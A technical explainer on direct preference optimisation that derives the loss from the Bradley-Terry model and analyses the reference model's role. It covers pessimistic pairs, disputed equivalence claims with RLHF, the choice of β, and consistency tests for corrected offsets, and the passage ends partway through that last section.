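# Correcting the reference model in direct preference optimisation

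## How direct preference optimisation uses a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and it measures the gain against a frozen language model, the reference model, which is usually a copy of the model that training starts from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method in which developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then optimise the language model against its scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the paper's DPO model beat the human-written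 summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for RLHF at its best setting.

The reference model is in the DPO loss for a sound mathematical reason, but researchers keep altering it. They clip its contribution, tilt it against some attribute, add offsets beside it, update it during training or drop it. Whether such a change fixes a problem or creates one depends on what the reference term did in the original loss.

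### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The logarithm of this probability is therefore a sum over tokens, which is a large negative number for a long answer. Small changes per token add up, so raising the probability of each of 200 tokens by 5 per cent adds nearly 10 to the sum.

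Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers take a model pre-trained on a large body of text and train it further to imitate good answers. In the standard recipe, they then sample two answers to each prompt from the SFT model and ask labellers which they prefer. Each resulting preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The policy, πθ, is the model being trained, and it starts as a copy of the SFT model. The reference model, πref, is a second copy that stays fixed throughout training.

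In practice, people often reuse public datasets whose answers came from another model, so the reference model may be only a stand-in for that model even before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, 170,000 conversations that each end in two answers from an unidentified large model. No matching SFT model was available, so they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred answers to narrow the gap between their reference model and the one that had produced the data.

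To turn choices into something trainable, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance that the higher-reward answer is preferred, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Using the model doesn't require believing that human values are a single number with logistic noise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends it only on the ground that it gives a simple loss. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no preference probability, so that amount cannot be inferred from comparisons. This property matters for everything below.

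### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose for a moment that the reward is known. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(πθ ‖ πref),

where the policy generates the answers y. The KL divergence is the average of log(πθ(y | x)/πref(y | x)) over those answers, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. Developers pay that price because a learned reward is trustworthy only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because a policy free to chase reward tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

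This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y | x)/πref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define

π∗(y | x) = πref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of πref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π∗) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. So π∗ is the KL-optimal policy: the reference model reweighted in favour of high-reward answers.

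The reference model must give every answer a positive probability, because an answer that starts at zero stays at zero however high its reward. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explicitly requires this full support of both the reference model and the model being trained. Neural language models meet the requirement in theory, though Zhao points out that the probability of a particular long answer can be extremely small.

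As a recipe for computing a policy the formula is useless, because Z(x) runs over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y | x)/πref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second, which contains the sum over all answers, depends only on the prompt. It cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so it can't be inferred from comparisons. Dropping it loses no generality, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if πref is positive everywhere, every reward function equals exactly one implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

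What remains is to put the trainable policy πθ in the place of π∗ and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. The result is easiest to read in margins. The policy margin is the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus its log-probability of the rejected one:

Δθ = log πθ(y⁺ | x) − log πθ(y⁻ | x).

The reference margin Δref is the same difference under the reference model. The DPO loss on a pair is

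−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The bracket Δθ − Δref is the relative margin, which Zhao calls the "reference-corrected log odds". The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss in just this form.

For each pair, the reference model contributes only one number, Δref. Developers can compute it before training and store it with the pair.

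### The gradient weight

Differentiating the loss shows how that number acts. A gradient step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction

∇ log πθ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log πθ(y⁻ | x),

which favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and it scales the step by β times the gradient weight

σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)).

The weight lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the relative margin is negative and shrinks as the margin grows. (The original paper's appendix swaps the two answers inside the weight, but the main text is correct.) Because the reference model is frozen, it affects a pair's step only through this weight, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

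Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer without this weight. On the summarisation task, it produced strings of one repeated word. They take this as evidence that the weighting matters. But removing the weight also removes the reference model, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the reference model.

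In this example, β = 0.1 and a pair has Δref = 2, which means that the reference model assigns the preferred answer e² (about 7.4) times the probability of the rejected one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so Δθ is also 2 and the relative margin is 0. The loss and the weight then depend on Δθ as follows.

| Policy margin Δθ | Relative margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
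| −8 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 2 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 22 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 32 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The starting loss of 0.693 is log 2, the loss when both responses in a pair are given an equal chance of being preferred. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) therefore subtracts log 2 from the loss to measure how far a policy has moved from chance.

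The values in the starting row don't depend on Δref. Pairs with reference margins of 20 and −20 both start at weight 0.5, although the policy already ranks the first correctly and the second wrongly, each by a wide margin. Later, the weight depends on how far the policy has moved on each pair since the start, not on whether it now ranks the pair correctly.

### Where training would end with unlimited data

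The loss above always puts the preferred answer first, and this hides the fact that the label is random. A second annotator might have chosen the other answer. To find the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited labels, it helps to order the two answers by a rule that ignores the label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests hashing the text. Call the answers A and B, and take every margin as A minus B. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators choose A with probability p = σ(Δr), where Δr is the true reward of A minus that of B. With h = β(Δθ − Δref), the expected loss on the pair is

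−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h).

Its derivative with respect to h is σ(h) − p, which vanishes when σ(h) = p and hence when h = Δr. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states the general version: the logistic loss is smallest at the log-odds of the label, and under Bradley-Terry those log-odds equal the reward difference. Solving for the policy margin gives the population optimum:

Δ∗ = Δref + Δr/β.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain the same expression by starting instead from the closed form for π∗ and taking margins. The ideal DPO and RLHF policies therefore have the same margin on the pair.

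Suppose that annotators in the worked example choose A 73.1 per cent of the time. Then Δr is 1, and the optimal margin is 2 + 1/0.1 = 12, the third row of the table. At that point, the 73.1 per cent of labels that favour A push the margin up with weight 0.269, and the 26.9 per cent that favour B push it down with weight 0.731, so the two effects cancel. The expected loss there is 0.582, the lowest any policy can reach on this pair. A training loss that approaches zero on a dataset full of such pairs is therefore a sign that the model has memorised the labels.

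The formula holds under conditions that no real training run fully meets. One is that the policy can set each pair's margin independently. A neural network shares its parameters across all pairs, so a change that helps one pair will also change the margins of others.

The dataset must also contain enough comparisons. If annotators compared A with B and C with D, but never compared answers across the two pairs, the labels don't determine how A ranks against C. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) state in *BA-DPO* that a best-fitting reward fits equally well after adding any function that takes equal values on the two answers of every compared pair. To determine the policy for a prompt, the comparisons have to link all its answers, directly or through intermediaries. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, ensure this by assuming that every candidate answer has some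 chance of entering a comparison. A language model has a practically endless stock of answers, so what happens to the uncompared ones depends on how the network generalises.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) makes an even more cautious claim. It shows that the gradient of the DPO loss vanishes at the KL-optimal policy but leaves open whether that policy is a global optimum. Under Bradley-Terry it seems to be one, because it reproduces the true preference probability on every pair at once, and no policy can achieve a lower expected loss. The optimum may not be unique, however, when the comparisons leave gaps.

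If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there are enough comparisons, the DPO optimum does not depend on how often each pair is compared. Chen and colleagues call this invariance fragile. In one of their cases, three answers beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a pattern that no reward function can represent. If all three appear in comparisons equally often, the DPO optimum is the reference model itself. If one appears more often, the optimum moves, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

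Finally, each answer must have some chance of being preferred. If every annotator always chooses A, then p is 1, Δr is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Zhao notes that minimising the logistic loss can keep widening margins when the labels are nearly separable. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming "non-degenerate preferences". Without that assumption, according to the 2024 work by Fisch and co-authors that they cite, implicit rewards drift towards infinity, and even preferred answers can end up with almost no probability.

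This last condition fails more often than the theory suggests, because a typical dataset has only one label per pair. The best margin for that pair alone is infinite, and only early stopping, or similar pairs with the opposite label, limits it. MultiPref, a public dataset that Ferrara and colleagues use, has more labels per pair than most. After they removed ties, it had 30,847 judgments on 10,461 comparisons, or about three each. The population optimum is best treated as the point a run moves towards, and a long run on few labels can overshoot it.

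### One convention for β

In all the formulas here, β multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. β also multiplies the relative margin inside the loss, so with a larger β the policy needs a smaller margin to express the same preference. A 73.1 per cent preference requires a relative margin of 10 at β = 0.1, 2 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 1. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

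Other papers use β differently. Chen and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the reference model. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) mixes the two conventions. It writes the optimal policy with exp(βr) and the implicit reward with a factor of 1/β, but its loss multiplies the relative margin by β, and these agree only when β is 1. A recommended value of β therefore has the same meaning in another paper only if both papers use the same convention.

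Even within one convention, the meaning of β depends on the scale of the reward. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* separates the strength of the KL penalty from the noisiness of the annotators and shows that the labels determine only the ratio of the two. Doubling both leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The formulas above avoid the ambiguity by using the Bradley-Terry model with unit scale, where a reward difference of 1 always means a 73.1 per cent probability that the higher-reward response is preferred.

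### Three faults that share the name bias

Papers on correcting DPO use "bias" for at least three different faults, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The population optimum Δ∗ = Δref + Δr/β helps to distinguish them.

When the reference model ranks two answers wrongly, the error affects the trained policy even if the annotators are right and the optimisation is perfect, because DPO adds its improvement to the reference model's margin, Δref. With β = 0.1, Δr = 1 and Δref = −15, the optimal margin is −15 + 1/0.1 = −5, so even the ideal policy gives the worse answer the higher probability.

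Δr includes annotator bias. Annotators may favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length or formatting, and the Bradley-Terry model counts all such preferences as reward. Ferrara and colleagues tested this by signing answers with first names as markers of gender and race, and simulating sixty annotators biased towards some of the names. The policy began with an even split between markers, but after DPO it put probability 0.96 on the favoured one.

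The reference model did not contribute to that shift, and a more accurate one would not have prevented it. More votes of the same kind could not have exposed it either. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a leaning shared by all annotators produces the same votes as a genuine difference in quality, so someone has to decide which it is using information other than the votes. Small leanings matter because the optimum divides them by β. A shared leaning of size c multiplies the odds of the favoured attribute by e^(c/β), which is about 22,000 for c = 1 and β = 0.1.

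Estimation error is the gap between the margin the trained policy reaches and the optimum Δ∗. It is a statistical bias, so it can persist even with unlimited and perfectly fair labels. It arises when no setting of the network's parameters produces the margin Δ∗ on every pair. A poor reference model only changes Δ∗, so it does not cause this error by itself, but it can move Δ∗ to values that a limited network cannot reach. Yang and colleagues measure the error by taking the best policy the network can represent and finding its largest error in margin over all pairs in the dataset. When that largest error is not zero, the network has to fit some pairs less closely to fit others better, and the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data, even if Bradley-Terry is exactly true.

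## Pairs on which the reference model prefers the rejected answer

A preference pair is pessimistic when the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability, so that Δref is negative. Before the policy can rank such a pair correctly, DPO "must overcome the reference odds", as Zhao puts it. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, argue that the training signal fades before this happens. They are right, though the amount of fading depends heavily on β. Yang and colleagues go further and argue that on many of these pairs DPO no longer optimises the same objective as RLHF. Their argument rests on a mistake, but there is a real problem behind it.

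### Premature satisfaction

On a pessimistic pair, the gradient weight σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) starts to shrink as soon as the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy still prefers the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1, Δref = −3 and Δθ = −1, so the reference model gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one, and the policy gives it 2.7 times. The relative margin is 2, so DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.119. A loss without a reference term, −log σ(βΔθ), would give it 0.731, about six times as much.

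| Policy margin Δθ | DPO weight | Weight without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start) | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −2 | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.269 |

When the policy reaches Δθ = 0, where it is about to rank the pair correctly, its DPO weight is σ(βΔref). The weight at that point therefore depends on the product of β and the reference margin, and the example uses an unusually large β. In their own DPO runs, Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for β. At β = 0.1, the weight of the example pair would barely differ, at 0.450 with the reference and 0.525 without it.

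Real reference margins are much larger than 3, though. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 46.69 on their data. For a pair with Δref = −47, the weight at the crossing point is 0.009 at the usual default of β = 0.1 and 0.385 at β = 0.01, so premature satisfaction is severe at the default and fairly mild at 0.01.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024; a different Chen from the one cited earlier on sampling) had described the same obstacle in terms of the loss in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−βΔref). With Δref = −47 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.009 before the ranking flips, so the average loss can fall a lot while the pessimistic pairs stay misranked.

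That is roughly what happened in their experiments. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10 per cent of the initially misranked pairs had flipped when validation loss reached its minimum. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model began to overfit.

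A developer could easily miss this because DPO training logs commonly report "reward accuracy", the share of pairs with a positive relative margin. The pair in Yuan and colleagues' example counts as a success on that measure. Chen and colleagues instead use ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which the policy itself gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one.

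### How common pessimistic pairs are

Yuan and colleagues computed Δref over the full training split of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, with three versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B. These were the pre-trained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on chat data, and the fine-tuned model after further training with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. The stronger models preferred the rejected answer less often, but even the SimPO-trained model did so on about 45 per cent of pairs.

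Chen and colleagues tested ten reference models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, and found similarly low ranking accuracy on nearly every dataset. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers barely improved the accuracy. They don't find this surprising, since a model trained only on the preferred answers learns nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones.

The figure of 45 per cent should be compared with a baseline above zero, because some labels are wrong. If the labels were random, any reference model would be pessimistic on half the pairs. If annotators picked the better answer 73 per cent of the time, a reference model that ranked every pair correctly would still be pessimistic on the other 27 per cent. On those mislabelled pairs, the fading gradient helps by limiting how hard the policy trains on the wrong label. Yuan and colleagues warn that their own remedy, which ignores the reference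 margin on pessimistic pairs, may amplify label noise when the reference model's ranking is correct and the label is wrong.

### Length as a confound

The count also depends on answer length. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a longer answer usually has a lower total. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 150 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −160 and −150, so Δref is −10 and the pair is pessimistic, even though the preferred answer has the higher average log-probability per token under the reference model.

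This matters because preferred answers tend to be longer, as Chen and colleagues note. They report ranking accuracy both ways for four preference-tuned models on the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a set of comparisons for testing such methods.

| Model | Accuracy by total log-probability | Accuracy by average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% |
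| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% |

These are trained policies, not reference models, but the arithmetic is the same. Changing the measure moves every model from below chance to slightly above it. The 45 per cent figure for the SimPO-trained reference is especially likely to be affected by this problem, because SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted pessimistic pairs using the total log-probability. Some of those pairs may be pessimistic only because the preferred answer is longer.

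Dividing by length doesn't settle which answer the reference model prefers either. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so the normalised ranking may describe a model that no one can run. The unnormalised likelihood is the model's actual probability for the text, and the DPO loss uses it, so the gradient fades on a long preferred answer regardless of why Δref is negative.

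In the example above, the reference model prefers the rejected answer because it is shorter, not because the model has misjudged quality. Subtracting Δref removes this length effect, which the policy and the reference model share. A loss that required Δθ > 0 would force the policy to make a specific 200-token text more probable than a specific 150-token text, and it is not obvious that this is desirable.

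### The claim that DPO and RLHF part ways

Yang and colleagues start from the population optimum Δ∗ = Δref + Δr/β, which is positive only if

Δref > −Δr/β.

They call this DPO's implicit assumption, and their main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if it holds for every pair in the dataset. Where it fails, RLHF still converges to the KL-optimal policy, but DPO supposedly optimises for an advantage over the reference model instead. They also define an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies with Δref < Δθ < 0, which still prefer the rejected answer but less strongly than the reference model does. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens as the policy margin approaches zero.

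Part of this is correct and useful. When the condition fails, the KL-optimal policy prefers the rejected answer or at best is indifferent. But that policy is the optimum of both RLHF and DPO, so the two methods share this failure. Substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model does not require Δ∗ to be positive, as Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix.

They then argue that DPO's optimum is infinite while RLHF's is finite, because the DPO loss on a pair always falls as Δθ rises. This argument compares DPO on labels that always favour the same answer with RLHF on a reward that implies mixed labels. On the same labels, both optima are infinite if annotators are unanimous and finite if they disagree.

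The proof of the theorem contains the same mistake. Its argument that the KL-optimal policy is not optimal for DPO is that raising the policy margin on one pair that violates the condition lowers the loss. With β = 0.1, a pair with Δref = −3 and Δr = 0.2 violates the condition, because Δref is less than −Δr/β = −2. The KL-optimal margin is −1, and raising it to +1 does reduce the loss on a label that favours the preferred answer, from 0.598 to 0.513. But Δr = 0.2 means that only 55 per cent of labels favour that answer. Averaged over all the labels, the loss rises from 0.688 to 0.693, so the KL-optimal policy is better.

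This step of the proof also doesn't use the violated condition, because the inequality involves Δr, β and the size of the change, but not Δref. If it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF differ on every pair, including those for which the other half of the theorem proves that they agree. Elsewhere in the appendix, Yang and colleagues give the DPO optimum as Δref + Δr/β, which is the RLHF value. Chen and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that the two objectives share this optimum, with no condition on the reference model. They also warned against treating one rater's choice as a deterministic preference.

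This argument partly captures a practical difference between the methods. With only one label per pair, DPO's training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas a separately trained reward model may smooth over single labels and assign a modest Δr. But this difference pushes DPO's margin up, towards the preferred answer and out of the undesirable solution space, so it can't explain why DPO gets stuck below zero.

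The undesirable solution space is less of a problem than its name suggests. It is non-empty whenever Δref is negative, whether or not the theorem's condition holds. A policy that starts at the reference model and improves gradually has to pass through it to reach a positive margin. With one-sided labels, the gradient there is small but never zero, so the policy leaves slowly rather than getting stuck. With mixed labels, training can correctly converge there, but only because the KL-optimal policy is also in that space.

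Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of a worse reference model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of their data, which raised the share of pessimistic pairs to 53.2, 56.9 and 60.1 per cent, and then ran DPO on the remaining data. During training, the share of pairs in the undesirable solution space rose from zero and then began to fall as some pairs' margins became positive, but under DPO many margins remained just below zero. This result is at least as consistent with slow optimisation as with a difference in objectives.

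The trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent after an adjustment for length. The paper says that more corruption made DPO worse, but the last figure is higher than the second. This experiment used a different judge, so the 25.1 per cent reported for ordinary DPO is not a fair baseline. The corrupted model was also the starting point for training, and a policy that has just learned to write rejected answers may do badly whatever reference term is in the loss. The paper's own remedy, a per-pair offset, did much better from the same starting points, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.

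### How often the optimum itself is wrong

Apart from the dispute about equivalence, the condition Δref > −Δr/β is still a good test of the objective. When a pair fails it, even perfect optimisation with unlimited labels would leave that pair misranked. On their conference poster, Yang and colleagues report a failure rate of 45.5 per cent. According to their paper, this was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, on a version of UltraFeedback labelled by a reward model called ArmoRM.

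That figure is almost the same as the share of pessimistic pairs, because the term Δr/β averages 0.20 in their data, which is small compared with the spread of 46.69 in Δref. In the experiment with corrupted reference models, the share of failures was at most 0.3 percentage points below the share of pessimistic pairs.

The average of 0.20 is suspiciously low, however. At β = 0.1 it implies an average Δr of 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would then choose the preferred answer only 50.5 per cent of the time. Either the labels are nearly random or, more likely, the rewards come from a scoring model whose scale does not correspond to Bradley-Terry odds. In the second case, the calculation badly understates Δr/β and overstates the failure rate.

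Chen and colleagues calculated the complement of this quantity, the ranking accuracy that a perfectly optimised policy would reach. They estimated Δr from the share of raters who chose each answer. For the four models in the table above, the median accuracy over a range of β values was between 93 and 99 per cent by total log-probability, so the objective would misrank only 1 to 7 per cent of pairs. These accuracies are probably too high, because where the raters were unanimous, Chen and colleagues replaced a share of 1 with a value just below it, which implies a very large Δr from only a few votes.

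A typical dataset presumably lies somewhere in between. We can get a rough estimate by assuming that the reference margins in Yang and colleagues' data are normally distributed with the spread they report. If Δr were 1 on every pair (a 73 per cent preference), the condition would fail on about 37 per cent of pairs at β = 0.1. If Δr were 3 (a 95 per cent preference), it would fail on about 23 per cent. Both percentages are still large, and they result from the KL penalty, which RLHF also uses.

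### Lowering β as a rival remedy

If the penalty for leaving the reference model keeps a pair misranked, lowering β can correct the ranking by weakening the penalty. With Δref = −3 and Δr = 0.2, the optimal margin is −3 + 0.2/0.1 = −1 at β = 0.1 and −3 + 0.2/0.05 = +1 at β = 0.05. Any β below about 0.067 gives the right ranking. Yang and colleagues recommend adjusting β when RLHF has this problem, and the advice applies equally to DPO because it has the same optimum. Any new loss for pessimistic pairs should therefore beat DPO with a well-chosen β, not just the default.

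A lower β also weakens premature satisfaction. On a pair with Δref = −47, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the weight at the crossing point from 0.009 to 0.087. The full gradient also includes a factor of β, but it still becomes almost five times as large. On a pair with Δref = −3, where fading was only a minor problem, the same change reduces the full gradient by nearly half.

That extra factor of β limits the remedy. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows that at a fixed learning rate a very small β leaves the policy close to where it started, because the gradients are too weak. In its runs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and plain stochastic gradient descent, the final divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002. It peaked at a β of around 0.002 to 0.003, and below about 0.001 training made little progress. AdamW, the optimiser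 most developers use, partly hides the effect by rescaling the gradients. A move from 0.1 to 0.05 stays well above this range, but it can still slow training because under plain gradient descent the policy has twice as far to go and takes steps half the size.

The more serious objection is that β applies to every pair. Halving it doubles Δr/β even on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. It also squares the effect of any bias the annotators share, so the bias that multiplies an attribute's odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 multiplies them by nearly 500 million at β = 0.05. A correction that acts only on pessimistic pairs could avoid this problem, provided the reference model is actually wrong on those pairs.

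DPO can still rank many pairs wrongly when β is low. Yuan and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B at β = 0.01. At that value, the optimum should rank most pairs correctly if annotators have even moderately clear preferences, and the fading is mild unless the margins are far larger than those Yang and colleagues measured. Yet after one epoch the policy ranked only 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. Most of that shortfall probably comes from too little training or a failure to generalise to new pairs, neither of which is specific to the reference term.

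### Ranking two answers and writing a new one

Both 2026 papers treat Δθ > 0 as the goal. Yuan and colleagues justify this by noting that the reference model is absent when the model is in use, so only the policy's own probabilities matter. That is true, but a deployed model writes a new answer rather than choosing between two stored ones. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a particular 200-token answer has probability e^(−200), so the model will never produce it. A slight difference in probability between two such answers is, by itself, weak evidence of what users will see.

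The margin can even improve while both answers become less likely. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier papers that observed this under DPO, and point out that the lost probability must go to other texts, possibly undesirable ones. Developers want the qualities that made the preferred answer better to become more common in the model's own writing. Whether this happens depends on how training on the pair generalises, which the sign of Δθ does not measure.

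Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and, at successive checkpoints, compared its ranking accuracy with its win rate on 500 prompts, as judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in training. Once the weights had moved far enough from the starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

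They then multiplied Δref in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, where 0 removes the reference model and 1 gives ordinary DPO. The two measures moved together more reliably when the factor was larger. Weakening the reference term is the easiest way to make the policy rank pessimistic pairs correctly, but in these runs, which used one small model and one dataset, a better ranking was least likely to come with better answers when that term was weak.

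## Properties a corrected loss should keep

A correction to the reference term changes a loss whose optimum is known, and the new loss may have a different optimum or none that anyone can write down. Many corrections put an offset h inside the DPO loss on a pair:

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) − h(x, y⁺, y⁻)).

A positive h raises the relative margin that the policy needs to reach a given loss. DPO's theory gives six tests for such an offset, and a developer can do all of them on paper. Some check whether the loss can still be read as a probability model of the labels, while others check only whether training behaves sensibly.

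### Equivalence to a tilted reference

The safest offset is a difference of two scores, h = f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻), where f is a fixed function of the prompt and one answer. A loss with this offset is ordinary DPO with another reference model. To prove it, define the tilted reference

π̃ref(y | x) = πref(y | x) exp(f(x, y)/β) / W(x),

where W(x) makes the probabilities add to one. W(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the new reference margin:

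Δ̃ref = Δref + [f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)]/β.

Because Δ̃ref = Δref + h/β, the expression β(Δθ − Δref) − h equals β(Δθ − Δ̃ref), the relative margin of DPO with π̃ref as its reference. The optimal policy is therefore the known DPO optimum, proportional to π̃ref exp(r/β), or equivalently to πref exp((r + f)/β). Its margin on a pair is Δref + (Δr + Δf)/β, where Δf is the difference in f.

The second form shows that tilting the reference by f has the same effect as adding f to the reward. Ferrara and colleagues derive their correction by adding a score for a declared attribute to the reward, and they prove that the sum over all answers still cancels.

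W(x) must be finite, but it can diverge if answers can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.005 after each token, so that its answers average 200 tokens. The probability of length L then shrinks in proportion to 0.995^L. At β = 0.1, a bonus f of just over 0.0005 per token outweighs that decay, and W(x) diverges. Capping the length makes the sum finite again, but most of the tilted reference's probability may then fall on answers close to the maximum length. A length penalty keeps W(x) finite without a cap.

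If an offset is not a difference of scores, Z(x) still cancels in the DPO derivation, because the cancellation does not depend on h. But the corrected loss is no longer equivalent to using a new reference model, so there is no longer a formula for the policy that training should reach.

### Swap consistency

For two answers A and B, let z be β times the relative margin of A over B. The loss treats σ(z − h(A, B)) as the probability that annotators choose A, and σ(−z − h(B, A)) as the probability that they choose B. Annotators can choose only A or B, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), they sum to 1 exactly when h(B, A) = −h(A, B).

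With a constant required margin, the probabilities of the two possible labels no longer sum to 1. For a margin of h = 1 and z = 0, each label has probability σ(−1) = 0.269, so the two sum to 0.538. Statisticians use the same formula for comparisons that allow ties, where the remaining 0.462 is the probability of a tie. That interpretation requires ties to appear in both the data and the loss, but preference datasets usually leave them out.

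Without the ties, the optimum moves. If annotators choose A with probability p, the expected loss is smallest where

p σ(h − z) = (1 − p) σ(h + z).

Solving this for h = 1 shows that the policy exaggerates every preference.

| Annotators choosing A | Best z under DPO | Best z with h = 1 | Share implied by that z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.65 | 84% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 98% |

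The exaggeration is also uneven. Suppose three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The best z is 1.65 for each neighbouring pair, which would put the outer pair at 3.30, but the best value for that pair is 2.88. No policy can meet all three targets, and the compromise depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The constant margin therefore removes DPO's independence from sampling frequencies, even though Bradley-Terry holds exactly.

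Clipping negative reference margins to zero, as Yuan and colleagues do, also fails the swap test whenever the reference margin isn't zero.

The test also applies to corrections that aren't offsets. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each pair a weight w, the probability that the recorded label matches the true preference. A label's modelled probability is w times its DPO probability plus (1 − w) times the opposite label's DPO probability. For any fixed w, the modelled probabilities of the two labels still sum to 1.

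### Cycle consistency

Swap consistency alone does not make an offset a difference of scores. The corrections around any three answers must also sum to zero:

h(A, B) + h(B, C) + h(C, A) = 0.

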